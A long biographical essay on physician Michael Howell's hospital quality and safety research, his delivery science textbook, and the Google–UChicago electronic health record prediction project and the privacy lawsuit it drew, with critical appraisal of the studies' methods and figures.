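# Michael Howell: from hospital quality leadership to Google's chief clinical officer

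## Medical training and patient safety work at Beth Israel Deaconess

Michael D. Howell is an American lung and intensive care physician and Google's chief health officer. He leads the health professionals who guide the company's health work, according to his Google Research profile, *Michael D. Howell, MD MPH*. Before Google, he worked in hospitals in Boston and Chicago, where he studied how medical care injures patients and what hospitals can change to prevent it.

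Hospitals call this work quality and safety. The people who do it measure how well a hospital delivers care, find where that care harms patients, and change the process to harm fewer of them. The field grew after 1999, when the Institute of Medicine, an American health advisory body, published *To Err Is Human*. The report estimated that preventable medical errors killed at least 44,000 Americans a year and perhaps close to 100,000.

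Howell did his early work at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston. In *Systematic Quality Improvement in Medicine*, Zeidel (2011), a physician leader there, started from the 1999 estimate and blamed the slow response to it on two habits of thought. Doctors saw themselves as craftsmen who design each patient's treatment individually, and they accepted many complications as a normal part of illness. Doctors who think bloodstream infections are unavoidable are unlikely to look for the step that let the bacteria in.

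Zeidel's remedy, borrowed from factories, was to standardise the tasks that staff repeat many times a day. His clearest example is central lines, the catheters that doctors thread into a large vein. The hospital let only certified staff insert them, gave everyone the same kit and the same five barrier precautions, and removed any line placed at another hospital within hours. Infections fell ninefold. A similar routine for patients on ventilators cut pneumonia tenfold, and Zeidel estimated that such measures in intensive care together prevented about 150 deaths a year. These are a hospital leader's own before-and-after figures, with no comparison hospital, though a ninefold fall that lasts for years is hard to attribute to chance.

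### From shuttle paperwork to intensive care

Howell described his route into this work in a 2023 Osmosis podcast interview, *What AI’s Rapid Progress Means for Healthcare and Health Information*. His one real job before medical school was at Rockwell, then the prime contractor for the space shuttle. By his account, it was as dull as a space job could be. He worked in the group that bought materials under federal contracting rules, where he analysed and automated the routing of forms.

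When Howell was an intern, a resident sent him running for the equipment to put in an emergency central line. The supply room was organized by part number, so the pieces for a single procedure were scattered around the room. He remembers thinking that this was the same problem he had seen at Rockwell, and that hospitals should have people who work on it. Then, in what he believes was his second year of residency, he was placed by chance on an experimental rotation in quality and safety, which residents joined for a period just as they would the kidney or heart service. Such rotations, now common, were new at the time.

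Howell entered residency expecting to become a primary care doctor, and he is not sure he had even been in an adult intensive care unit (ICU) as a student. He was drawn to critical care because it combined urgent, hands-on work and diagnostic puzzles with a good deal of explaining to families what was happening, often because nobody had done so properly before.

Howell spent fourteen years in Boston. In his first job after fellowship, the specialist training that follows residency, he was responsible for quality and safety in the nine adult ICUs at Beth Israel Deaconess. He also taught at Harvard Medical School. His published biographies, including Google Research's and AIMed's *Michael Howell, MD, MPH*, list his doctorate in medicine and master's in public health but not the schools that awarded them.

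### A printer in the basement

One of Howell's projects from those years dealt with septic shock, in which an overwhelming infection makes the circulation fail. Doctors disagree about much of its treatment, but Howell considers it settled that late antibiotics do harm. He wanted to shorten the time between the decision to treat and the first dose. He told people to go faster and tried everything he and his colleagues could think of, but the median time did not change.

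He then gave the problem to a new project manager, the first person he had ever hired. He told her to stand in the ICU until somebody said that a patient needed antibiotics, then follow the order until the drug was in the patient's vein. She found that the pharmacy approved the drugs in about two minutes, although the staff had agreed that slow approval was causing the delay. She followed the order down to the basement, where the pharmacy prepared the dose after a printer produced the label. The printer stood at ninety degrees to the technician, who could not see the labels arrive, so orders sat there until someone noticed them.

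She turned the printer around. She also had the ICU stock the nine most commonly used antibiotics that keep well, so those doses no longer had to come up from the basement. Howell recalls dramatic improvements and says she probably saved more lives with that printer than he has in his career.

Howell recalled this years later on a podcast. It is not a published result, and he gave no times from before or after the changes. The two changes were also made together. The printer gets the credit because it makes the better story, but keeping drugs a few steps from the bed may well have saved more minutes. The method is the more useful part of the anecdote. A group of experienced people agreed on the cause of the delay, and the error was found only when one person walked through the whole process.

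Howell spent a year as interim head of pharmacy at one of the Harvard hospitals, which he did not name. Drugs were that hospital's largest budget item after salaries, and his staff sent out about 10,000 doses a day. He said the experience left him with a deep respect for administrators.

### Triggers: a rapid response system without a special team

Howell and his colleagues' best-documented project dealt with patients who deteriorate on ordinary wards. Before a patient's heart stops in hospital, their breathing, pulse or blood pressure has often drifted out of the normal range. Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon (2015), in *Rapid response systems*, put the usual warning period at around six hours. A rapid response system is a procedure that brings clinicians to the bedside when set warning signs appear, before the patient's heart or breathing stops.

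Beth Israel Deaconess's Triggers programme, which began in 2005, summoned the clinicians already caring for a patient when that patient deteriorated. Medical Xpress' *Triggers study evaluates regular staff, ICU specialists* (2012) lists them as the patient's nurse, the intern, a respiratory therapist and the senior nurse on the floor. Most American hospitals instead send a separate team from the ICU.

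The criteria left little room for argument. Howell and Patricia Folcarelli, the hospital's director of patient safety, went through them in a podcast for a malpractice insurer, CRICO's *Patient Status Changes Trigger Call to MD*. A nurse called a trigger for any of these new developments:

- a heart rate below 40 or above 130
- a blood pressure below 90
- a breathing rate outside set limits
- an oxygen saturation below 90% despite extra oxygen
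- less than 50 millilitres of urine in four hours
- a sudden change in consciousness
- marked concern on the nurse's part, whatever the numbers

A doctor then had to come to the bedside, write a note with the nurse, and telephone the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the case. The hospital later added a criterion for high-flow oxygen masks, because some nurses who were reluctant to call had been turning up the oxygen instead, which hid the problem.

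Much of the difficulty was social. A nurse would phone to say she was thinking of calling a trigger, and the doctor would talk her out of it. Folcarelli's staff taught nurses to say instead that the patient had triggered and that they would meet the doctor at the bedside. Some physicians had expected many calls about vague nursing worries, but such calls were rare and the worries were usually justified. Howell told of an attending who wrote to him angrily about a night-time call for fast breathing in a patient whose care the attending had already planned. The patient's heart stopped four hours after the call, and the attending came to support the trigger system.

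Howell, Ngo and Folcarelli evaluated the programme in *Sustained effectiveness of a primary-team-based rapid response system* (2012). They studied unexpected deaths and all deaths in hospital across 171,341 consecutive adult admissions over 59 months: 22 months before the programme, six while the hospital introduced it, and 31 after.

| Comparison of the periods before and after | Unexpected deaths | All deaths in hospital |
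| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw figures | 0.09% to 0.02% (72% lower) | 2.1% to 1.9% (not significant) |
| Adjusted for patients' age, illness and similar factors | odds 80% lower | odds 9% lower (not significant) |
| Adjusted also for the trend over time | risk 65% lower | risk 5% lower (not significant) |

The percentage reductions look very large because unexpected deaths are rare. Based on the rounded rates, these deaths fell by about 7 per 10,000 admissions, or one in roughly 1,400, when the programme began. Maharaj and colleagues record 53 calls per 1,000 admissions at the hospital, more than three times the average for adult systems. If the programme caused the whole fall, staff answered about 75 or 80 calls for each unexpected death averted. The hospital hired nobody for the programme, and Howell acknowledged that it added work. Each trigger required a visit, a note and a phone call, and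 he saw no way to reduce that.

The last row of the table reflects the study's design, an interrupted time series. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the new programme gets credit for any improvement already under way. In an interrupted time series, analysts estimate the existing trend, project it forward, and count only the departure from it. Here the estimate shrank from 80% to 65%, which suggests that most of the fall would not have happened anyway.

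The study design cannot separate the effect of Triggers from the effects of other changes at the hospital around the same time. Zeidel's account shows that Beth Israel Deaconess was running many improvement campaigns in those years, and the study had no comparison hospital without the programme.

### What counts as an unexpected death

The result also depends heavily on which deaths count as "unexpected". Maharaj and colleagues list the study's outcome as deaths in hospital excluding patients with a do-not-resuscitate order. Zeidel's figures for the programme also exclude patients in intensive care. Restricting the count to unexpected deaths is sensible. If a patient with advanced cancer has chosen not to have her heart restarted, her death is not a failure of monitoring, and counting it would obscure the deaths that a ward might have prevented.

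But under this definition, the programme could reduce unexpected deaths without saving anyone. A trigger brings in senior doctors, and their talk with the family may lead to a do-not-resuscitate order. If the patient then dies, the death no longer counts as unexpected. In the studies that Maharaj and colleagues pooled, about one call in ten led to a new do-not-resuscitate order. They had no figure for Boston, but at Boston's call rate the same proportion would mean some 50 new orders per 10,000 admissions, compared with a fall of 7 unexpected deaths, so reclassification could in principle explain the whole fall.

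Relabelling deaths cannot change total mortality, so the failure to find an effect there matters. But total mortality is an insensitive measure of the programme's effect. Unexpected deaths made up only about 4% of all deaths before Triggers began, so eliminating them would have cut the total by about 4%. The study's margin of error on total deaths ran from an 18% reduction in the odds to a 2% increase, which was too wide to detect an effect of the size Howell was looking for.

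In *Unexpected versus all-cause mortality as the endpoint*, Brunsveld-Reinders, Ludikhuize and colleagues (2016) reanalysed a Dutch multicentre trial of rapid response teams, counting only deaths among patients for whom doctors had set no limits on treatment. The benefit looked larger on that measure than when all deaths were counted, as in Boston. They also found that the teams had not led doctors to limit treatment more often. This makes relabelling a less likely explanation for the Boston result, but does not rule it out. A real reduction in preventable deaths seems more likely, though its size is somewhat uncertain.

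### Later evidence on rapid response

Reviews of the field have moved towards finding a modest benefit. A meta-analysis in 2010 found no reduction in adult hospital deaths. In 2015, Maharaj and colleagues pooled 29 studies with more than two million patients, including Howell's, and found 13% fewer deaths and 35% fewer cardiac arrests in adults, though results varied widely between studies. Howell's was one of only five with a stronger design than an uncontrolled before-and-after comparison.

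That weakness is serious, because hospitals were improving in any case. In a randomised trial across 23 Australian hospitals, those without a team improved about as much as the uncontrolled studies had reported for hospitals with one. A better comparison comes from Montpellier, where one hospital out of four introduced a team led by an intensive care specialist. Boris Jung and colleagues reported at the *French Intensive Care Society, International congress* (2016) that unexpected deaths fell from 21.9 to 17.4 per 1,000 admissions in that hospital and did not change significantly in the other three. However, the French rate before the change was more than twenty times the rate in Boston, which is too large a gap for differences in ward safety to explain. The two groups were evidently counting different patients and different deaths, so their percentages are not comparable.

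Howell made a more distinctive claim about staffing, writing that the cheaper approach "produces outcomes comparable with ICU-based approaches" and suggesting that scarce ICU specialists might do more good by staying with the critically ill. Zeidel added a psychological reason to prefer the patient's own doctors, which was that staff may hesitate to summon a specialist from another unit. The high call rate in Boston is consistent with this.

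The 2012 study had no arm with an ICU team, so the comparison relies on results from other hospitals, which had different patients and used different definitions. Maharaj and colleagues found that having a physician on the team made no significant difference to mortality, but that does not show whether the physician should come from the ICU or the ward. Almost every other adult team in their review included ICU staff, so the case for doing without them depends heavily on this one hospital. The study is still useful evidence for a small hospital with few specialists, where the realistic alternative may be no system at all.

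### Acid-suppressing drugs and *C. difficile*

Triggers concerned how staff respond when a patient gets worse. Howell had also studied whether acid suppressants, a common class of drugs, were making some patients worse. Doctors prescribe them to treat ulcers and reflux and to prevent stomach bleeding. H2 blockers are milder than proton pump inhibitors. Because stomach acid kills swallowed bacteria, there was reason to suspect that suppressing it might help *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe and sometimes fatal diarrhoea, often after antibiotics.

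In *Iatrogenic gastric acid suppression and the risk of nosocomial Clostridium difficile infection*, Howell, Novack and colleagues (2010) examined 101,796 discharges from one medical centre over five years. ("Iatrogenic" means caused by treatment, and "nosocomial" means caught in hospital.) They grouped patients by the strongest acid suppression each had received.

| Strongest treatment received | Patients infected | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
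| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% | 1 (reference) |
| H2 blocker | 0.6% | 1.53 (1.12–2.10) |
| Proton pump inhibitor, daily | 0.9% | 1.74 (1.39–2.18) |
| Proton pump inhibitor, more than daily | 1.4% | 2.36 (1.79–3.11) |

An odds ratio of 1.74 means that the odds of infection were 74% higher than in patients who took no acid suppressant. Before adjustment, patients on a daily proton pump inhibitor had about three times the risk of those who took none. Older and sicker patients, and those on antibiotics, are more likely to get acid suppressants and more likely to get *C. difficile* whether or not they take them. Howell and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses, antibiotics and a propensity score, which is an estimate of how likely each patient was to receive acid suppression given everything else in the data. These adjustments removed more than half of the excess. Two other methods,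 one of which matched treated patients to similar untreated ones, gave similar estimates.

The remaining effect is small in absolute terms. If the drug is the cause, a 74% increase on a base of just under 0.3% means about one extra infection for every 450 to 550 patients on a daily proton pump inhibitor.

The argument that acid suppression is the cause relies on the pattern in the table, where risk rises with each step up in treatment. If suppressing acid lets the bacterium through, suppressing more acid should let more of it through. A hidden difference between patients could produce this pattern only if it rose in the same order, which rules out many rival explanations. The most obvious one remains possible, because doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, and any frailty that the hospital's data failed to capture would probably rise with treatment too. Howell and colleagues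 therefore claimed only further support for a "potentially causal" role. Researchers would have to assign the drug at random to break the link between how ill patients are and what they take.

A risk of one in 500 is well worth taking for a patient with a bleeding ulcer, but even an uncertain harm matters when a patient gets the same drug out of habit and has nothing to gain from it. A hospital can stop such prescriptions. Howell returned to the subject in January 2015 with an article listed as "Reducing Inappropriate Acid Suppressives" on MDedge's author page, *Michael D. Howell, MD, MPH*.

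## Chief quality officer in Chicago and the textbook on healthcare delivery science

After Boston, Howell joined University of Chicago Medicine, where he became chief quality officer. His published biographies do not date the move, but he was publishing with Chicago researchers by 2015 and left for Google in October 2017. As chief quality officer, he was the senior physician who oversaw quality of care at the health system, according to Health Evolution, a network of health care executives.

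In Boston, Howell had been responsible for nine intensive care units. He told Osmosis that the Chicago job was a natural extension of that work, beyond critical care to everything the health system was responsible for. UChicago Medicine's 2022 announcement *Thomas Spiegel appointed Vice President and Health System Chief Quality Officer* describes the duties of a later holder of the post in more detail. Spiegel was to oversee patient safety, value-based care (in which insurers pay for results more than for the number of treatments) and efforts to make clinicians' work easier. Howell's duties may have differed somewhat.

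It is hard to say how much safer the hospital became under Howell. The University of Chicago Department of Medicine's *Powerful Connections* (2017) reported the hospital's eleventh consecutive "A" from the Leapfrog Group, an independent organisation that grades American hospitals on safety twice a year. The run is a good sign for the hospital, but it is weak evidence about any one officer because it covered more than five years and the work of many people.

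### A research centre inside the health system

In 2016 the health system set up the Center for Healthcare Delivery Science and Innovation (HDSI), with Howell as founding director. Healthcare delivery science uses research-grade methods to study how hospitals and clinics organise and deliver care. For example, a delivery scientist might ask why an antibiotic that drug trials have shown to cure an infection takes two hours to reach the patient, and whether a new procedure shortens the wait.

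According to HDSI, medical research often concentrates on "the what, not the how". Health services researchers have the methods to test a new procedure, but they usually work apart from the people who run hospitals. Managers change procedures often, sometimes daily, but seldom test rigorously whether the changes helped. Howell's centre was meant to put both groups in one place. HDSI says it brings together nurses, economists, data scientists, supply chain staff and others, and provides research money, training and practical support for projects inside the health system.

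UChicago Medicine gave two reasons for founding the centre when it did. First, treatment and the system that delivers it had become much more complicated. Howell said that the delivery system "may now be as complex as a living organism". Second, much more data had suddenly become available. In 2008 only 1.5% of American hospitals had a comprehensive electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's diagnoses, tests, orders and notes. Once most hospitals had one, routine care also generated data for research.

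The comparison with an organism is meant to change how people study hospitals. A physician does not assume that a drug will work just because its mechanism makes sense, since the body may respond unexpectedly. Howell wanted the same caution about new hospital procedures. The comparison has limits, because hospital departments compete for money and staff in a way that organs do not.

*Center for Healthcare Delivery Sciences Launches* (Krumme, 2015) describes a centre at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston similar to the one in Chicago. The Boston centre pointed out that only about half of heart attack patients keep taking their heart drugs over the long term. Dartmouth's *What is Health Care Delivery Science?* similarly defines the field as research on the "how" of care.

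A centre inside a health system gets access to its records and staff, but its researchers are judging their own employer's projects, and a disappointing result may be unwelcome. Howell ran the Chicago centre for less than two years, which is too short to show much. The arrangement outlasted him, as HDSI's list of former colleagues includes Craig Umscheid, who was both chief quality and innovation officer and vice president for healthcare delivery science.

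### Which warning score works best?

One Chicago study examined how to spot a patient who is about to deteriorate, a problem familiar from Howell's work on rapid response in Boston. The Boston nurses called for help when any single sign crossed a limit. Many hospitals instead use an early warning score, which adds up points for each abnormal sign so that several mild abnormalities can together trigger a call for help.

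In 2016 an international task force on sepsis, the dangerous reaction to infection that can lead to septic shock, recommended a simple new score called qSOFA. Patients get one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and an altered mental state, and two points count as a warning. The task force intended qSOFA to improve on the older SIRS criteria, which use temperature, pulse, breathing and white blood cells. A large share of hospital patients meet the SIRS criteria at some point. But nobody had compared qSOFA with the general early warning scores that hospitals already used, such as the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) and the British National Early Warning Score (NEWS).

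Churpek, Snyder and colleagues made that comparison in *Quick Sepsis-related Organ Failure Assessment, Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome* (2017). Howell, a co-author, helped conceive and design the study. The team used de-identified records of adults admitted between November 2008 and January 2016. They selected 30,677 patients whose doctors had first suspected an infection in the emergency department or on a ward, which they inferred from orders for both a laboratory culture and an intravenous antibiotic within a set time. Of these patients, 1,649 (5.4%) died in hospital. The researchers calculated each patient's highest value on each of the four scores before any move to intensive care.

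Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random one who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.0. In a group where two patients died, with scores of 9 and 5, and three survived, with scores of 3, 5 and 7, there are six possible pairs of one death and one survivor. The patient who died has the higher score in four pairs, the lower score in one, and the same score in one, which counts as half. The AUROC is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75.

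| Score | AUROC for death | Warning level | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEWS | 0.77 | 9 or more | 71.9% | 27.8% |
| MEWS | 0.73 | 5 or more | 71.4% | 35.0% |
| qSOFA | 0.69 | 2 or more | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| SIRS | 0.65 | 2 or more | 93.8% | 87.7% |

The AUROC doesn't measure how many alarms a ward would have to answer, so the last two columns matter more to a nurse. At these levels, NEWS would have flagged about 9,300 patients and qSOFA about 11,700, yet NEWS would have caught about 50 more of those who died. SIRS caught nearly everyone who died because it flagged nearly everyone. About 6% of the patients it flagged died, barely more than the 5.4% in the whole group.

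Most patients who later died or entered intensive care had met two SIRS criteria 17 hours beforehand, compared with 12 hours for a NEWS of 7 and five hours for two points on qSOFA. Lowering the qSOFA threshold to one point increased the warning time to 17 hours, but flagged almost as many people as SIRS did. Much of the apparent difference between qSOFA and SIRS therefore came from their different thresholds.

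Using each patient's highest score makes all four scoring systems look better than they are, since a patient may reach that score only shortly before collapsing. When the researchers counted only scores up to when doctors first suspected infection, a NEWS of 9 identified just 18% of the patients who later died or went to intensive care, about the same as qSOFA. A hospital has to keep recalculating the score to get the benefit.

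Churpek and colleagues concluded that hospitals already using NEWS or MEWS had no reason to retrain their staff on qSOFA. That is sensible, although all the patients came from one hospital of about 500 beds. Evidence from elsewhere is less favourable to NEWS. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* cite a pooled analysis of 26 studies in which NEWS flagged 73% of patients who died and 48% of those who survived, while qSOFA flagged 46% and 18%. Neither score is plainly better on those figures, because NEWS misses fewer deaths but raises many more false alarms. The choice depends on how many staff a hospital can send to check on flagged patients.

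Chicago already used predictive models to forecast how full the hospital would be each week and to list high-risk patients, whom intensive care nurses then visited without waiting to be called. But Howell told Schweich (2017), in *The University of Chicago Medicine Collaborates with Google on Machine Learning Research*, that even the best model in the world only turns "a light red or green", which helps no patient until doctors and nurses respond. The 2017 study compared scores but did not test whether patients did better when staff acted on them.

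### The argument of the textbook

Howell wrote the textbook *Understanding Healthcare Delivery Science* (Howell and Stevens, 2019) with Jennifer Stevens, who directs the Center for Healthcare Delivery Science at Beth Israel Deaconess, his old hospital. The book is for administrators and clinicians as well as researchers. McGraw-Hill published it on 17 December 2019, when Howell had been at Google for two years.

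Howell and Stevens present the field as a new way to close the old gap between research on health services and the running of them. In its summary of the book, McGraw Hill adds that hospitals still introduce new treatments as if they were the simple "physician's workshop" of a century ago, and that American health care delivery spends only 0.1% of its revenue on research into how it delivers care. The percentage depends on what counts as research. The Boston project that turned a printer around, for example, would probably not appear in any research budget. But even if the true figure were several times higher, it would still be tiny compared with what drug companies spend on research.

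The book's central idea is that health care is a complex adaptive system. A jet engine is complicated, but an engineer who understands each part can predict how the whole will behave. In a complex adaptive system, the parts are people and groups who respond to one another and change what they do. The Boston nurses who turned up the oxygen instead of calling a trigger adapted in this way, and no one could have predicted it from a diagram of the procedure.

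*Redesigning Health Care with Insights from the Science of Complex Adaptive Systems* (Plsek, 2001), an appendix to an Institute of Medicine report, had already applied the idea to American health care. But if each hospital adapts in its own way, a procedure that works in Boston may fail in Chicago, and even a careful study of one hospital is a poor guide to the next. The best response is probably for hospitals to measure the effect of a change locally even when it has worked elsewhere, and much of the book is about how to do that.

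The first of the textbook's three parts explains what the field is and why health care needs it. The second describes tools for making changes, including teamwork, leadership and the investigation of accidents. The third, on analytics, takes up more than half the pages and covers topics from databases and surveys to machine learning.

Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. The publisher quotes endorsements, including one from the health executive Sachin Jain, who called it "a landmark text", but publishers choose these to sell books. The book's place on the 2024 list of core titles from Doody's, which advises medical libraries on what to buy, is somewhat better evidence that people outside the project found it useful.

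### Lean and control charts

One chapter in the second part covers Lean, a method of process improvement that grew out of Toyota's car factories. Its users follow a job from start to finish and look for steps that add nothing for the customer, or in healthcare, the patient. They sort this waste into eight kinds: defects, overproduction, waiting, unused talent, transport, excess stock, needless movement and unnecessary processing. Howell told Osmosis that his early job at Rockwell, which involved routing forms, had been Lean work of a sort.

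In the case of the delayed antibiotics in Boston, the labels sitting unseen in the printer were a waste called waiting, and carrying each dose up from the basement was a waste called transport. Keeping drugs in the intensive care unit removed the transport but added stock, which is also a waste because drugs expire on the shelf, so it makes sense to keep only a few common antibiotics that store well, as the hospital did. Lean helps people find such trade-offs, but somebody still has to check whether the change worked.

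Control charts, which the book covers in its chapter on everyday analytics, are a simple way to check whether a change in a hospital's figures is real. These figures go up and down by chance, and a manager who reacts to every bad month will spend much of the year responding to chance variation. A control chart plots a figure over time, with a line at the average and a limit on each side, usually three standard deviations away. (The standard deviation measures how widely results normally scatter.) A point outside the limits suggests a real change.

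Suppose a hospital averages nine patient falls a month. For independent events like these, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, so here it is three. The limits, set three standard deviations from the average, are therefore 0 and 18. A month with 14 falls looks alarming but is within the range of chance, while a month with 20 calls for an investigation.

Going by the published rates, Beth Israel Deaconess had two or three unexpected deaths a month before its rapid response programme. The lower limit on a control chart of those deaths would be zero, so no single month could be low enough to signal an improvement. For rare events like these, analysts therefore also look for runs of months on the same side of the middle line. If nothing has changed and each month is equally likely to be above or below that line, the chance that eight given months in a row all fall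 below it is one in 2⁸, or one in 256.

A run like that is good evidence that something changed, but it does not show the cause. A later chapter of the book, on programme evaluation, therefore covers methods for estimating cause and effect without a randomised trial. Howell's rapid response study had used one such method, the interrupted time series.

### Machine learning as a third version of risk prediction

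Howell had worked with predictive models for more than 15 years by 2017, according to UChicago Medicine, and the book treats machine learning as a continuation of that work. Chapter 16 is called "Predictive Modeling 1.0 and 2.0" and chapter 17 "Predictive Modeling 3.0: Machine Learning". Chapter 17 has a section on translating epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, into the terms of machine learning. (The numbers are separate from the AI 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 that Howell later used for eras of artificial intelligence.)

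Much of the translation is a matter of vocabulary. What an epidemiologist calls a risk factor, a machine learning engineer calls a feature, and both try to estimate the probability *p* of an outcome such as death. The standard statistical tool is logistic regression:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the patient, such as age or pulse, and each *b* is a weight that the computer fits to past cases. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. For a drug, *x* is 1 if the patient takes it and 0 if not. A weight of 0.554 means that taking the drug multiplies the odds by 1.74, which is the odds ratio that Howell and colleagues reported for *C. difficile* in patients on a daily proton pump inhibitor.

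In this equation, each fact adds a fixed amount to the total. A fast pulse may be much more worrying when blood pressure is low, but the equation accounts for that only if the statistician suspects it and adds a term for the combination. Many machine learning models can find such combinations on their own, and some can also use doctors' notes and X-rays, which do not fit easily into a column of numbers. But they usually need far more data, and it is harder to see why they gave a particular patient a high score. Because there are so many possible combinations, they can also learn quirks of one hospital's records that do not hold elsewhere.

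Researchers can judge both kinds of model by the same tests, including the AUROC on patients whose data were not used to build the model. This is a strong reason to teach the two kinds together, because a hospital can then check whether the newer model outperforms the older one by enough to justify the extra work.

The next chapter covers risk adjustment, in which analysts use predicted risks to judge hospitals fairly. If a model predicts 60 deaths among a hospital's patients and 50 die, the hospital has done better than expected, even if its raw death rate is high. But any error in the model carries over into the assessment of the hospital. If the records leave out frailty, the model will predict too few deaths at a hospital that takes the frailest patients, and good care there will look dangerous.

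## The patient-records partnership and the move to Google

In May 2017, Google announced that it was working with University of Chicago Medicine to predict patients' outcomes from their electronic records. Howell helped lead the work on the Chicago side as director of HDSI, the health system's delivery science centre, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google Research expands healthcare team with UChicago Medicine hire*. The partners hoped to prevent unplanned readmissions, costly complications and deaths. Google was already working with Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco on the same problem.

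Becker's Hospital Review's *Appeals court rejects data privacy lawsuit against UChicago Medicine, Google* dates the start of the Chicago partnership to 2016. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2020), a ruling in a patient's lawsuit over the project, dates it to 2017. Either year is defensible, since the data agreement is from December 2016 and the public announcement came five months later.

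Under the agreement, the hospital gave Google the records of every adult who had used its inpatient, outpatient or emergency services between 1 January 2010 and 30 June 2016. The hospital had de-identified the records by removing names and other identifying details, though the lawsuit disputed how thoroughly. They included diagnoses, procedures, drugs, laboratory results and vital signs. Unlike UCSF, Chicago also left in the dates of service and the free-text notes. In return, Chicago got a perpetual licence to use the resulting models for its own non-commercial research.

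The notes mattered to Howell, who told UChicago Medicine that it had been "amazingly frustrating" to build predictive models for years without them, because the traditional tools of statistics "simply can't use free text or images". Logistic regression, for example, works only on numbers, and a program that searches the notes for "pneumonia" would wrongly flag a patient whose notes say "no sign of pneumonia". Howell overstated the limit slightly, since researchers can pay people to read notes and code them by hand, but no hospital could do that for every patient every day.

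### One long sequence per patient

*Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018) reported how the models performed on the Chicago and UCSF data. Howell was one of 35 authors and had been at Google for seven months when the paper came out in May 2018.

Until then, analysts usually built a predictive model by choosing one outcome, picking a few variables and cleaning them by hand. Published models used a median of 27 variables and data from a single centre. By a common estimate, cleaning and merging the data took 80% of the effort. Analysts had to repeat much of that work at the next hospital, which might record the same blood test under a different code.

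Rajkomar and colleagues tried to skip this step. They converted each record into FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data, and arranged its contents in chronological order, with blood results, drug orders and the words of nurses' notes in a single sequence. The model could use any item in the sequence, called a "token", as a predictor. FHIR gives records a common structure but doesn't standardize the names hospitals use, so the researchers left the neural network to learn from the data which entries mattered.

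The data covered 216,221 hospital stays by 114,003 patients, though the paper's abstract mistakenly gives the number of stays as the number of patients. The sequences contained about 46.9 billion tokens. That total is the average of roughly 217,000 tokens per stay multiplied by the number of stays, so it probably counts a patient's early history once for every stay. The team trained the models on about 90% of the stays and tested them on the other 21,751.

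| Outcome and time of prediction | Deep learning AUROC (hospital A, hospital B) | Simpler clinical score (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital, 24 hours after admission | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.85, 0.86 |
| Unplanned readmission within 30 days, at discharge | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| Stay of a week or more, 24 hours after admission | 0.86, 0.85 | 0.76, 0.74 |

The abstract gives slightly different ranges, 0.93 to 0.94 for death and 0.75 to 0.76 for readmission. The new model also roughly halved the false alarms. Staff would have had to check seven or eight flagged patients to find one who went on to die, compared with 14 or 15 using the older score.

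The simpler scores in the table were weak baselines. The one for death was a logistic regression with 28 factors, while the neural network had tens of thousands of possible predictors for each patient. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of more data from that of deep learning, and a logistic regression given the same records might have closed much of the gap. Rajkomar and colleagues also cited an earlier model that had reached 0.91 for death in hospital. Its patients were different, but a gain from 0.91 to about 0.94 is much smaller than one from 0.85 to 0.95.

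The notes Howell had hopes for were evidently not essential to good predictions. Only Chicago had supplied them, yet the two hospitals' scores were within 0.02 of each other on every task in the table. This is not a clean test, because the hospitals had different patients. The paper did not test his point about images, because the records from Chicago and UCSF did not include X-rays.

In one worked example, the notes clearly did help. A woman with metastatic breast cancer had 175,639 tokens in her record a day after admission. The neural network put her risk of death at 19.9%, against 9.3% from the older score, and she died ten days after admission. The older score had relied mostly on her pulse and three blood tests. The network had picked out fluid and infection around her lungs, her antibiotics, a nurse's assessment of her risk of pressure sores, and the brand name of a chest drain. The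 network's prediction was better, but her doctors had written those notes themselves and presumably knew how ill she was.

Much of the model's information was also old. A day before patients arrived, it could already predict deaths with an AUROC of 0.87 at one hospital and 0.81 at the other. A model can score very well by identifying people who have been gravely ill for months, yet give nurses little warning of a sudden collapse.

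Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledged that accurate predictions might not improve care and that only prospective trials could show whether they do. Their study used old records, so the predictions did not affect any patient's treatment. To show a benefit, researchers would have to give the predictions to some wards and not others, then compare the patients' outcomes. Howell had made much the same point in Chicago when he said that a model only turns a light red or green.

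### *Dinerstein v. Google*

Matt Dinerstein stayed at the Chicago hospital twice in June 2015. In 2019 he sued Google and the university on behalf of everyone whose records had gone to the company. In his *Amended Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Dinerstein, 2019), he said the transfer was probably "the greatest heist of consumer medical records in history". By his account, Google had long struggled to get such data. In 2008 it offered people a place to store their medical records, but too few used it. In 2017 it applied for a patent on a system that would pool records from many patients and predict their future care. He took this as proof that Google had wanted to sell a product all along.

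Dinerstein's privacy argument was about the dates and the notes. Google already knew where many patients had been, because their phones reported their location. If a phone entered the hospital on a certain morning and left three days later, and only one record had an admission and a discharge at those times, Google could work out whose record it was. Dinerstein said his own phone had been sending Google his location throughout that year. He did not allege that Google had matched anyone to a record.

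The notes posed a different problem because a doctor may write down a patient's job, relatives or home town anywhere in the text. Dinerstein quoted Samuel Volchenboum, a university informatics official and a co-author of the 2018 paper, who had told a Google conference that removing the details required by law "might not be enough" to keep patients anonymous. Howell and colleagues at Google later tested software for removing identifying details in *Customization Scenarios for De-identification of Clinical Notes* (2020). According to the abstract on his Google Research profile, systems fully customised to a set of notes removed 97% to 99% of identifying information, while off-the-shelf systems mostly removed over 90%. Even at 99%, notes containing a million identifying details would still have 10,000 left. The study did not use the Chicago notes, so it does not show how well the hospital had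 cleaned them.

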